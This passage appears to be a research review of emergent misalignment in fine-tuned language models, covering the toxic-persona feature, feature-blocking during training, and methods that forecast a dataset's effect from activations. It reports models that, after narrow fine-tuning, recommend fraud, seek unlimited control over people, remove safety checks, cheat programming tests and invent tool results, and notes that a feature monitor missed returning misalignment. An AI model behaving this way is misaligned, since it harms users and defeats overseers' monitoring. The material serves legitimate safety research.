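No published study appears to have used a circuit to predict which new prompts will produce unfaithful reasoning. The closest is a test in which Lindsey and colleagues changed the suggested answer to the cosine problem. Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes predict failures earlier than the circuit-based detectors do, but they don't rely on an explanation of how a model works backwards. The predictions about new cosine problems would be an easy place to start, because researchers could check them against the model's written answers before tracing more circuits.

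## What the persona account of emergent misalignment predicts

In 2025, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an explanation of emergent misalignment that several teams have tested on new models and datasets. During initial training on human writing, a model learns to imitate many characters, including malicious ones. A malicious or sarcastic character is more likely than a helpful assistant to give wrong advice about car maintenance, so fine-tuning on such advice strengthens the features for that character. Because the same character would also recommend robbery and fraud, the model starts recommending them too.

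### Finding the toxic persona

Wang and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoder on the base version of GPT-4o, before OpenAI turned it into an assistant, because they expected the important representations to form at that stage. To narrow their 1,000 candidate features to ten, they first kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment when steered at a fixed strength. They then tried each at a range of strengths, allowing at most 10 per cent of answers to become incoherent.

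The most powerful of the ten features is called the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. In chats, it activates on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), especially those that have the model play an unrestrained character. It separates these from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including one for long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

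When the researchers steered GPT-4o towards the toxic persona feature and offered it one wish, it asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Steering with this feature can therefore cause misalignment as well as suppress it. But neither result is a successful prediction, because the researchers had selected the feature for these effects on the same test prompts.

Another experiment tested the proposed explanation for why training strengthens the feature. Adding the toxic persona direction to the original model made the answers in every incorrect-advice dataset more probable and the answers in almost every correct-advice dataset less probable. Training on bad advice would therefore reward the model for activating this feature, as the account requires. Some reasoning models that the team had rewarded for bad answers also mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning, though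 that reasoning may not reflect how the models produced their answers.

### Looking for the character before fine-tuning

If fine-tuning strengthens something the model already has, researchers should be able to find it without examining a misaligned model. Nadaf tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). He gave the model identical answers after two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. For each of four subjects, the differences in activations gave a small group of directions, and these groups overlapped about 650 times as much as random groups would.

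Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad data while removing these directions from its activations. The share of misaligned answers was zero, compared with 27.7 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. Removing an equal number of random directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4 per cent misaligned answers.

This is a better test than the original steering experiments because the directions came from a model that nobody had misaligned. But removing them also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the training data, so it may have stayed aligned simply because it had no bad behaviour to generalise. This objection doesn't apply to the result of adding the directions, though all the evidence comes from one model. That model was already an assistant, so the experiment can't show that the character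 dates from initial training.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the search in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). In all four, fine-tuning on bad medical, legal or security advice strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features for refusals and for being an assistant. They chose about 30 features per model, mainly by their labels, and steering with a fifth of these caused misalignment. Steering with one feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62 per cent of answers misaligned, while fine-tuning never made more than 35 per cent misaligned in any model.

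For three of the models, they also steered with 50 features picked at random from those that fine-tuning had changed most. At their best setting, the random features averaged at most 0.2 per cent misaligned answers, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 per cent for the features chosen by label. How much fine-tuning had changed a feature did not predict how strongly it would steer, but its label did help to predict this, which supports the claim that the important features represent characters and their manner. In two models, however, the features that most strongly induced misalignment failed to suppress it across all the datasets.

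### A warning at 5 per cent

Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on mixtures of 6,000 good and bad answers. When only 5 per cent of the answers were bad, the toxic persona feature became substantially more active, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment tests. Misaligned answers first appeared when bad answers made up between 25 and 75 per cent of the mixture, depending on the data. Subtly wrong health advice caused misalignment at 25 per cent, while insecure code caused mild misalignment at 75 per cent.

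The researchers propose using such features as an early warning, which could be valuable to developers. But to get the 5 per cent reading, they had to fine-tune a model on the mixture and then measure its activations on the test prompts, so the reading is not a forecast from the training data alone.

It is also unclear what failure, if any, the reading predicted. The misaligned answers came from other models, trained on more bad data, and the model trained on 5 per cent bad data never failed the test. That model may have had a hidden fault that a better test would have found. Or the feature may rise a little without doing any harm, in which case an alarm at that level would be false. Training the same model further on the same mixture would help to show which is true.

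A separate experiment comes closer to a real warning. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on programming tests. The model scored zero on the main misalignment evaluation, but its toxic persona feature was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions. On other tests, it was more likely to claim results from tools it didn't have, remove safety checks and invent facts about events after its training. So higher activity in the feature accompanied misbehaviour that the main evaluation missed. However, of the three behaviours, steering with the toxic persona feature increased only the last two. A different feature, for one character deceiving another, strongly affected the false claims about tools.

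The feature also separated all the aligned models in the study from all the misaligned ones. This was partly to be expected, because the researchers had ranked the features using nine of the misaligned models, and the training data for most of the others had been made in a similar way.

### Blocking the features

If persona features carry emergent misalignment, preventing them from strengthening should prevent the misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on bad financial advice and used steering to find 20 features that could both cause and reduce the resulting misalignment. They then started again from the original model, adding a penalty to the usual training loss:

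penalty = λ × the sum of max(0, *z* − *z*₀)² over the chosen features.

Here *z* is a feature's strength in the model during training, *z*₀ is its strength in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If a feature's strength is 2 in the original model, a rise to 3 adds a penalty of λ and a fall to 1 adds none. For features that misalignment weakens, the penalty applies to falls instead.

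With financial advice as the training data, the results on 29 prompts that had played no part in choosing the features were as follows.

| λ | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 21% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% |

The strongest penalty made 12 per cent of answers incoherent. Updating only the layers up to the one with the penalty gave a similar reduction without this incoherence.

The account also makes a riskier prediction. If different kinds of bad data all strengthen the same character, features found with financial advice should also prevent misalignment from bad legal or medical advice. Across six domains, the same 20 features cut misalignment by up to 95 per cent. At a slightly weaker setting, they cut it by 93 per cent, and the models' success at giving the bad advice in their training data fell by only about 4 per cent. This answers the objection to Nadaf's experiment, since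 these models learned to give the bad advice but mostly did not become misaligned more broadly.

The controls are also good. Penalising 20 random features did not reduce misalignment, and penalising the 20 that fine-tuning had changed most reduced it only partly. The penalty stopped some features from rising and others from falling, and swapping the two groups made it much less effective. But the method doesn't require any feature to represent a character. Its success shows that a small set of features controls misalignment across several kinds of data, and a different interpretation of those features would predict the same result.

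Longer training brought the misalignment back. After two passes through the financial data with λ at 3,000, about 32 per cent of answers were misaligned, even though the blocked features stayed suppressed throughout. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations.

- The features might have changed their meaning during training. The sparse autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.
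- Later layers might have learned to produce misaligned answers without the blocked features. But misalignment also returned when the researchers froze every layer after the blocked one.
- The model might have found other directions at the blocked layer or earlier. A new search found 20 more features there that could steer misalignment, with a little over half the average effect of the first set. Blocking both sets kept misalignment lower during longer training.

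The researchers also replaced the misaligned model's activations at the blocked layer with the original model's for every token it generated, and the misalignment disappeared. This locates the problem at or before that layer, but the replacement removes everything fine-tuning had changed there, so the researchers can't tell from this result which features were responsible.

The 20 features therefore contribute substantially to emergent misalignment but aren't necessary for it. The persona account could still be correct if the model represents the malicious character in many directions and the penalty covered only some of them. In that case, the text that activates the new features should again involve villains, sarcasm or jailbreaks. If it doesn't, the model has learned to misbehave without the character, and the account is incomplete. The result also shows a limit of the proposed warning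 system, at least when training discourages the monitored features. A monitor that tracked only the blocked features would have detected no problem while a third of the answers were misaligned.

### Predicting which questions will go wrong

A misaligned model doesn't fail equally on every question. One version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B trained on insecure code averaged 80 out of 100 for harmlessness when a user needed money quickly, and 97 on a JSON version of the same question. The current persona account doesn't specify which questions or formats should bring out the misaligned character.

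Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to predict such differences from activations recorded before the narrow fine-tuning. They ran each test question through the original model, measured its activations along 150 random directions, and squared the values. They then fitted a simple regression to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers would be. The table gives the cross-validated results for activations at the last token of the question. R² is the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for, and the errors are on the 100-point scale.

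| Training data | Test questions | R² | Typical error | Error if every prediction is the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad financial advice | 1,414 everyday questions | 0.39 | 20.6 | 26.5 |
| Bad financial advice | 320 questions about harm | 0.49 | 17.1 | 24.1 |
| Insecure code | 320 questions about harm | 0.38 | 18.6 | 24.0 |

Across all versions of the method, R² ranged from 0.22 to 0.52. The researchers shuffled the scores 200 times, refitting the regression each time, and no shuffled version did as well. This shows that the activations contain information about which questions the model will fail on.

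The regression needs scores from a model already fine-tuned on the bad data, so it can predict scores for new questions but would not help a developer who had not yet trained on that data. The only baseline was the average score, which is easy to beat if some topics are riskier than others. Activations encode a question's topic, so a reader who sorted the questions by topic might predict the scores as well. All three cases also involve Qwen models.

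The study gives little support to the persona account in particular, since random directions have nothing to do with characters. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the persona framework "could be more high level and correlational than mechanistic". To test the account directly, researchers could steer the original model towards the toxic persona on each question, rank the questions by how much the answers worsen, and predict that fine-tuning will most worsen the answers to the highest-ranked questions.

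Nadaf's study also includes a different prediction, for individual questions. It calculated how far the first training step would push the model towards a misaligned answer on each of 75 groups of prompts. This correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual movement over up to 375 steps. But a first step on harmless chat pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than a first step on insecure code did. The method seems mostly to identify prompts where any training would change the answer, and that again doesn't depend on a persona.

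### Stories about villains

The account seems to imply that any text that strongly activates persona features could misalign a model. To test this, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the features they had found. Many were stories about villains, domination and the abuse of power. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment. But fine-tuning did cause it after the researchers had a language model turn the same content into questions and answers, even in models other than the one whose features they had used to select the documents.

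A defender of the account could reply that a story about a villain teaches the model about the character without making the assistant play the part. This reply is plausible, but it adds to the account after the prediction had failed. It is also testable, since it implies that bad answers written by people should misalign a model if they appear as the assistant's replies.

The evidence on this is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that training models on the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from a public website caused broad misalignment, as the reply predicts. But the most popular answers also caused some misalignment, and it is hard to see why good chemistry answers would strengthen a malicious character. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on several sets of human-written code and answers, some of them faulty. The toxic persona feature was not very active afterwards, and misalignment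 stayed below 1 per cent once they excluded incoherent models. Some of the harm from human-written data may therefore come from a more general disturbance of the model's earlier training.

### Why some models stay aligned

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on secure code in some runs and insecure code in others. They had each model complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code, it wrote that it would track the person down with a gun.

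Training on insecure code made only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B significantly more misaligned in both of two runs. Three other models became significantly more misaligned in one run. The correlation between model size and misalignment was 0.67, driven mainly by models with more than 200 billion parameters. This figure includes GPT-4o, whose size the researchers had to estimate. Nadaf's results with a 14-billion-parameter model fit this pattern. After training on insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, no more often than after training on the same code presented as educational.

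Small models can become misaligned too. Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained an 8-billion-parameter model on bad financial advice, and 40 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Training on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 of Schreiber and Goldstein's models, though part of that effect may be the models applying the narrow lesson they were taught, since some of the test sentences concern people's safety. Insecure code seems to be a weak trigger that works reliably only in very large models.

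The persona account did not predict this pattern. Nobody seems to have derived a size threshold from it beforehand, though a supporter might now say that larger models represent malicious characters in more detail. Vetter and colleagues' figures allow a rough check of a related idea, that models with stronger persona features should be easier to misalign. Gemma 3 27B had the strongest feature and the highest average misalignment after fine-tuning, about 29 per cent. But Gemma 2 9B, which had three features that could each produce misalignment more than 30 per cent of the time, had the lowest average, about 21 per cent. Four models are too few to settle whether the idea is right, but there is no sign of a simple relationship among them.

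The account does better on the kind of misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues found that different datasets strengthen different mixtures of features. Obviously wrong advice activated a feature for sarcasm in fiction more than subtly wrong advice did, and led to more absurd answers. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) later compared six datasets on Qwen 2.5 32B and also found distinct personas. However, an account with many possible characters can fit almost any pattern of misbehaviour unless researchers say in advance which character a dataset will strengthen.

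*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a larger extension of the persona account. Fine-tuning may move the assistant towards a darker character and also damage the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. This damage might explain failures that don't look like the work of one consistent villain. The extension would be better supported if it correctly predicted which datasets cause the damage.

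Training length presents a more specific difficulty. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training on insecure code. In the runs that ended in misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the coding task before any misalignment was detectable. They could have stopped training DeepSeek-V3.1 after 8 of 40 steps, when it had learned almost all of the task and was still aligned. When the training data was medical advice, misalignment appeared earlier, after the models had learned about 39 per cent of the task. Schreiber and Goldstein had no access to intermediate copies of GPT-4o, but training it at a much lower learning rate removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the coding skill.

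If activating a malicious character makes insecure code easier to predict, the character should strengthen while the model is learning the task, not after it has almost finished. The late onset of misaligned answers is therefore hard to reconcile with the account, unless persona features strengthen well before the answers change, as they did in the models trained on 5 per cent bad data. Researchers could test whether the features in DeepSeek-V3.1 at step 8 are already stronger than in a copy trained for 8 steps on secure code, as the account predicts. If the features strengthen only when the answers become misaligned, they would not give an early warning, and something else must explain how the model learned to write insecure code.

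## Forecasting the effect of a training dataset from activations

Most tests of the persona account begin with a model already fine-tuned on bad data. A developer deciding whether to use a dataset needs to know its effect before training. Three methods try to predict this effect by running the data through the model and examining the activations. Projection difference estimates how far training on the data would push the model along a chosen trait. Manipulating Data Features adds the data's average activations to the model and records how its answers change. A study of the Dolci dataset compares the features of preferred and rejected answers.

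### Comparing the training answers with the model's own

Projection requires a direction for each trait, such as sycophancy. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how researchers find one. They prompt a model to show the trait and prompt it again to suppress it. Another model scores the answers, and the researchers keep only those that are coherent and clearly follow the prompt. The direction, often called a persona vector, is

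*v* = (average activations in sycophantic answers) − (average activations in non-sycophantic answers).

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted working directions from OLMo-3-7B, an open model, after only 0.22 per cent of its initial training, and these directions could still steer the finished assistant. This supports the persona account's claim that a model represents such characters before it becomes an assistant, which Nadaf could not test.

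Suppose a dataset gives the answer *y* to a question *x*, and the model's own answer would be *y*′. If *a* stands for the activations, the projection difference is

*v* · [*a*(*x*, *y*) − *a*(*x*, *y*′)].

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) attributes this formula to a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen and colleagues. To assess a whole dataset, researchers average the result over its examples. If the dataset's answers average 5 along the sycophancy direction and the model's own answers average 2, the difference is 3, and training should make the model more sycophantic. For the same dataset, the difference is zero if the model's own answers also average 5, because the model already answers that way.

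Kowal and colleagues show how this formula relates to influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. For a behaviour φ and an example *z*, the influence is

−∇φ · *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*).

Here ∇*L*(*z*) describes how the training loss on the example changes with each model weight, ∇φ does the same for the behaviour, and *H* describes the curvature of the loss. They take φ to be the model's activation along *v* on a test question and then make three approximations.

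1. They ignore the curvature. Leaving signs aside, this reduces the influence to *v* · *Mg*, where *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations on the training example. *M* describes how a change in the weights that shifts the activations on that example also shifts them on the test question.
2. They ignore *M*, as though every shift carried over unchanged from the training example to the test question.
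3. They replace *g* with the difference between the activations for the dataset's answer and for the model's own.

The second approximation is the most worrying for forecasting emergent misalignment, because *M* would indicate whether training on mathematical mistakes affects the answer to a question about revenge. Without *M*, projection should work best when the training data resembles the test questions.

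Experiments by Kowal and colleagues fit this expectation. They made four datasets, each half harmless and half flawed, and ranked the examples by how much they should increase a trait called "evil". They then removed the highest-ranked examples, retrained Qwen2.5-7B and measured the trait. Projection did better than influence functions on objectionable opinions and bad medical advice, which are close to the test questions. It was less reliable than influence functions on flawed solutions to maths problems, and a simpler version that omits the model's own answers sometimes failed completely on such data. But projection was much faster, taking 142 seconds for 1,000 examples compared with 1,161 for influence functions, and it needs only the model from before training on the dataset.

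Retraining gives good evidence that the highly ranked examples cause the trait. Training on only the top 10 to 20 per cent often produced a more "evil" model than training on the whole dataset. But half of each dataset was flawed by design, so the experiment shows which examples in a harmful dataset cause the harm. Determining whether an unfamiliar dataset is harmful is harder.

A forecast that uses gradients doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Nadaf's forecast, based on the gradients at the first training step, implied that insecure code would push the model further towards misalignment than the same code presented as educational. But after training, the insecure code had caused no more misaligned answers than the educational code. The gradient also pointed more strongly towards misalignment when Nadaf kept the insecure code but broke its connection to the prompts, which is hard to explain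 if the gradient mainly reflected the intent behind the code.

### Two datasets with the same projection

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested projection on datasets that contain false answers but nothing obviously harmful. They produced wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports rules, and sorted them into five levels of wrongness. Qwen3.6-27B gave misaligned answers to 4 per cent of unrelated questions after training on the mildest mathematical errors, and to more than 60 per cent after training on the worst.

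The researchers also ran all 20 datasets through an untrained Qwen2.5-7B and projected the activations onto eight trait directions. Within each subject, the projections for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism generally rose with the level of wrongness. Across all 20 datasets, the correlations of these three projections with measured misalignment differed greatly.

| Trait | Correlation with misalignment |
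|---|---|
| Dishonesty | 0.05 |
| Overconfidence | 0.55 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.78 |

Researchers forecasting false answers would naturally have chosen dishonesty as the trait to measure, but it would have been useless for comparing datasets on different subjects. Machiavellianism did well, but choosing it now would mean selecting a trait after seeing the results. To make a forecast, researchers would have to commit to that trait and a threshold, then test both on datasets about other subjects.

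In another experiment, the researchers taught the model a single false fact, such as that Remain won the United Kingdom's 2016 referendum on EU membership. They generated two sets of answers for each of 12 facts. For one set, they instructed the model to assert the false claim and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described a world in which the claim was true. They deleted the instruction and the description before training, so both datasets contained ordinary questions with answers based on the same claim.

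The instructed version caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Yet the two versions had similar projections on all eight traits, even after the researchers subtracted the projection of a matching dataset with true answers. Both versions scored higher than the true datasets on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. Projection therefore distinguished the false datasets from the true ones but did not predict which false version would cause more misalignment.

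Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the harm comes from training a model to assert what it doesn't believe. They used a truthfulness probe to measure how strongly each trained model still represented the true fact. For the instructed datasets, that strength correlated with misalignment at 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another, with Pluto as the one clear exception among the facts. A developer can take this measurement only after training, but the untrained model's disbelief in the wrong answers can be measured beforehand. In the experiment with five levels of wrongness, that disbelief correlated with later misalignment at more than 0.8 in every subject on the first set of questions. It could not have distinguished the two versions of a false fact, though, because the model starts with the same belief in both cases.

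### Ranking hundreds of values

A positive projection is also hard to interpret by itself. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a 2026 post from the MATS research programme, points out that a direction extracted for one trait may include a general component that almost any training data would share.

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) provides evidence for such a component in trained models. It fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each for a different trait, and measured how their activations shifted on neutral prompts. A direction common to all 24 accounted for about half the length of each shift. With this direction removed, traits expected to be opposites, such as caring for humans and acquiring resources, pointed no further apart than random pairs. A dataset that teaches one trait therefore won't necessarily have a negative projection on the opposite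 trait's direction.

The MATS researchers avoided the problem of the general component by comparing values with one another. They found directions for up to 265 values, such as playfulness and sensitivity to mental health. For each dataset, they ranked the values by how strongly the data projected onto their directions, and compared this ranking with how the values changed after training. The correlations were mostly positive, but the researchers call the overall results "somewhat inconclusive". Using only 1 per cent of a dataset gave similar predictions.

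The baseline was text embeddings, which represent a text's meaning without using the target model. The embeddings did better than activations on ordinary fine-tuning data. But for a dataset of buggy code, the embeddings did not predict the changes, while activations predicted them moderately well. This is the study's best evidence that the model's own activations can improve a forecast.

Most of the changes also seem to reflect one underlying change in how willing the model is to refuse requests. Many safety-related values rise when the model refuses more often and fall when it refuses less. A method could rank hundreds of values fairly well by predicting this one change correctly. The researchers wrote a second test without refusals to reduce the problem, but the values still tended to move together.

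A forecast can be wrong if it ignores the answers the model would give on its own. For training data that pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one, the researchers used the difference between the two. In a dataset meant to teach harmlessness, the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted a safer model. Training instead made the model less safe, because even the preferred answers were much less safe than the model's own, which the calculation had left out.

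### Injecting the data's average activations

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, use no trait directions. Their method, Manipulating Data Features, runs each of *n* training examples through the untrained model and averages the activations at the last token. It does this separately for each layer:

*h̄* = (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ)/*n*.

The researchers then add this average to the model's activations *a* at every layer while it answers test questions, giving

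*a* + α*h̄*,

where α sets the strength of the injection. This is steering, with the dataset's average activations as the direction. The forecast is the share of the steered model's answers that show the behaviour in question.

Mengru Wang and colleagues tested the method on subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a preference from data that never mentions it. For example, a model instructed to love pandas extends lists of numbers, and another model trained on those lists comes to prefer pandas. Similar datasets, made of ordinary requests and answers, were meant to teach a preference for the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan or New York City. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on each dataset and asked it about its favourite animal, leader or place. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the target.

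| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predictions for pandas and the UK are close. The prediction for Reagan is in the right direction but misses most of the effect, and the one for New York is in the wrong direction. The four predictions are off by an average of 40.5 percentage points, compared with 46 for predicting no change for any target. The predicted rises are all between 7 and 13 points, while the real changes range from a fall of 72 points to a rise of 89.

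The result for New York may have little to do with the hidden preference. Training on control data with no hidden preference also cut the rate, to 0.8 per cent. Fine-tuning itself seems to have removed the model's tendency to favour New York, and adding the average activations of the data doesn't reproduce that effect.

The close predictions are also less impressive than they look, because the researchers tried injection strengths from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. When they averaged 32 of the Reagan examples, the predicted rate was 18.8 per cent at a strength of 1, 21.4 per cent at 2 and 3.2 per cent at 3, where the model's answers had begun to break down. They say the right strength varies with the model and task. A developer with a new dataset would not yet know the outcome, so they could not choose the strength this way.

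"Best" seems to mean the strongest expression of the behaviour while the model still makes sense, not the prediction closest to the real rate. In one of their safety tests, a strength of 1 would have given a more accurate prediction than the one they reported, so they probably did not fit the predictions directly to the outcomes. But they chose the strength after seeing the steered model's answers to the test questions, which makes the forecast partly a post hoc fit. The method also could not have predicted the fall for New York, because a strength of 0 leaves the model unchanged, so the highest rate in the range can't be below the starting rate, apart from sampling noise.

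The researchers also recorded a prediction of zero whenever the injection moved the rate by less than a threshold, which varied between models and tasks. Their results therefore show a predicted change of zero for the ordinary control data, although the injection did shift the rates somewhat.

Other tests used 200 prompts designed to get unsafe responses from Qwen3-14B.

| Training data | Unsafe before | Predicted | Unsafe after |
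|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions that discuss safety | 40.75% | 47.25% | 41.85% |
| Harmless instructions that don't | 40.75% | 52.10% | 44.85% |
| Secure code | 40.75% | 45.05% | 47.85% |
| Insecure code | 40.75% | 44.85% | 45.40% |

Fine-tuning on secure code raised the unsafe rate by 7.1 points, compared with 4.65 for insecure code. The test prompts try to persuade the model to ignore its restrictions, and fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals. The test doesn't measure whether the model gives malicious answers to ordinary questions, so the larger increase from secure code doesn't necessarily contradict emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code causes the harmful behavior.

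The method did predict a higher rate for secure code, but only by 0.2 points. With ten answers to each of the 200 prompts, each rate has a margin of error of about two points even if all the answers are independent, so the correct order is no evidence that the method can tell the two datasets apart. For the harmless instructions, the method also put the datasets in the right order but greatly overestimated both rises.

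The method's main advantage is that it takes less computing time than training, at 449 seconds compared with 2,519 for the panda data. It also had some success with other models, though on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct it predicted a panda rate of 23.2 per cent when the real rate was 63.4 per cent. A fairer test would set the strength using the panda and UK datasets, then apply it unchanged to new ones.

### Preferred and rejected answers in Dolci

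Dolci is an open collection of training data that includes pairs of answers to the same prompt. In preference training, a model learns to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to predict what Llama-3.1-8B would learn from these pairs.

Individual features are often too narrow to represent a whole behaviour, so the researchers grouped features that tend to be active together. In each pair of answers, a feature scores +1 if it is active only in the preferred answer, −1 if it is active only in the rejected answer, and 0 otherwise. A group's score, *u*, is the average of its features' scores. If two of a group's four features are active only in the preferred answer and the other two are active in both answers or neither, *u* is 0.5.

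They also sorted the pairs into topics, using features from both answers without regard to which one was preferred. The predicted effect of the data on a group of features within a topic is

Δ = (average *u* within the topic) − (average *u* in the rest of the data).

If *u* averages 0.5 within a topic and 0.1 elsewhere, Δ is 0.4. The subtraction is necessary because preferred answers may, for example, be longer and so activate more features of every kind. The researchers kept only effects that had the same sign in both halves of the data. In a second version, they sorted the pairs by features of the prompt to find behaviours that training on the data would produce only in response to certain requests.

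To check the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues compared the model's answers before and after preference training. For dataset-wide features, the predicted changes accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9). For prompt-specific features, the figure was 58 per cent. They think this figure is lower partly because some groups of prompts make up only about 0.1 per cent of the data, which may be too little to change the model.

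Both figures come from prompts in Dolci. The model's new answers were not in the dataset, so this is more than a check of fit, but there was no distribution shift. Preference training directly rewards the difference between preferred and rejected answers, so a strong correlation on the same prompts may show little more than that the training worked and that the features describe the answers well. A useful comparison would be how well simpler properties of the answers, such as length, bold text and refusals, predict the changes.

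The method's more interesting success was flagging groups of examples in which the preferred answers complied with unsafe requests. The researchers then tested the model on separate safety benchmarks and found that it scored lower after preference training. In one example, the model refused an unsafe request before this training but complied, with disclaimers, afterward. Training on Dolci also made three other models, with up to 70 billion parameters, comply with harmful requests more often. They refused harmless requests less often too, so they may have learned to refuse less in general. The MATS researchers likewise found that the Olmo-3 assistant became less safe after its preference training, which used the same family of data.

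This is a better forecast than the two correlations because the test prompts came from elsewhere. It also identified the failure from the data, whereas projection and Manipulating Data Features can only measure a behaviour someone has already thought to look for. However, the prediction had no numerical threshold, so a fall of any size would have counted as a success.

The prompt-specific version flagged four stranger behaviours: flattering users who propose theories in physics, writing questionable fan fiction, recognising which benchmark a question came from, and adding links to answers on sensitive topics. All four became more common after training. The links were almost always invented, so the method also predicted hallucination. But the researchers picked these cases because they were the most interesting, and the four successes are hard to interpret without knowing how many flagged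 behaviours did not appear.

### What each method fixed in advance

None of these studies appears to have published its predictions before training the models. The formulas determine much of each prediction, but each method leaves at least one important choice open.

| Method | Fixed by the method | Left open | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection of false-answer datasets | trait directions, formula | which trait to trust, what level is dangerous | unrelated to the data |
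| Manipulating Data Features | formula, use of every layer | injection strength, smallest change that counts | unrelated to the data |
| Dolci study | features, grouping, score | which flagged behaviours to test | from Dolci for the correlations, from elsewhere for safety |

The open choice is most damaging for Manipulating Data Features, because changing the injection strength can change a prediction from a rise to a collapse. For projection, the choice of trait matters mainly when the datasets cover different subjects. In the Dolci study, the researchers scored every group of features and compared all the scores with the results, so they had less freedom to choose a favourable correlation. They could still choose which of the flagged behaviours to test separately.

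### Mechanism or correlation?

A correct forecast from activations shows that the model's response to the data before training contains information about what training will do. It doesn't show that training works through the part of the model the researchers measured. The information may be in the text itself, which would explain why text embeddings sometimes predict changes in values just as well. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.801 on new models and datasets for a forecaster that reads the data but doesn't use the target model's activations.

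Manipulating Data Features provides some causal evidence, since injecting the panda data's average activations makes the model name pandas more often. But training might produce the same preference in another way. If training works like the injection, the trained model's activations should have shifted roughly in the direction of *h̄*, and blocking that shift during training should prevent the preference. The results for Reagan and New York suggest that the injection captures only a small part of what training does.

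Projection difference involves a more specific claim about mechanism, since its formula approximates the effect of a training step. If that claim is right, two datasets with equal projections on the relevant traits should do roughly equal harm. The two versions of each false fact are evidence against this, although the comparison used a dataset of true answers in place of the model's own answers. A defender could say that the relevant trait was not among the eight, which would be worth testing if they named the trait and used it to predict which of two new datasets will do more harm.

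Nadaf prevented misalignment by removing persona directions, which suggests that the trait directions may still be part of the mechanism. A direction could be necessary for the harm even if the data's projection onto it poorly predicts how much harm will follow.

Bhalla and colleagues could test causes more directly because they also changed the training. They adjusted the reward for each answer by its score *s* on a feature, from *r* to *r* − λ*s*, where λ sets how strongly the feature is discouraged (if positive) or encouraged (if negative). When they used this to encourage refusals, models of several sizes refused more harmful requests without a matching rise in refusals of harmless ones. This supports the claim that the features they found can be used to control what a model learns about safety.

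For fan fiction, however, training still made the behaviour somewhat more common after the flagged examples were removed. Data from an earlier stage of training contained a much larger set of similar stories, and the researchers suspect that the remaining preference data strengthened a tendency the model already had. The forecast was correct, but the examples it was based on were not the only cause of the behaviour.

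## Whether the forecast needs the mechanism

Bhalla and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to predict that preference training on Dolci would make a model less safe. The preferred answers they flagged complied with unsafe requests, so someone who read those answers might have predicted the same decline in safety. If a method that ignores the model's internals predicts the same failures equally well, a correct mechanistic forecast is little evidence for the explanation behind it.

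Suppose again that an explanation gives each of ten chosen inputs an 80 per cent chance of failing, and that eight of them fail. Against an alternative that gives each input a 20 per cent chance, this result favours the explanation by 4,096 to 1. But perhaps the inputs simply look difficult, and a person who knows nothing about the model's internals would have given each a 70 per cent chance. Against that person's forecast, the ratio is only

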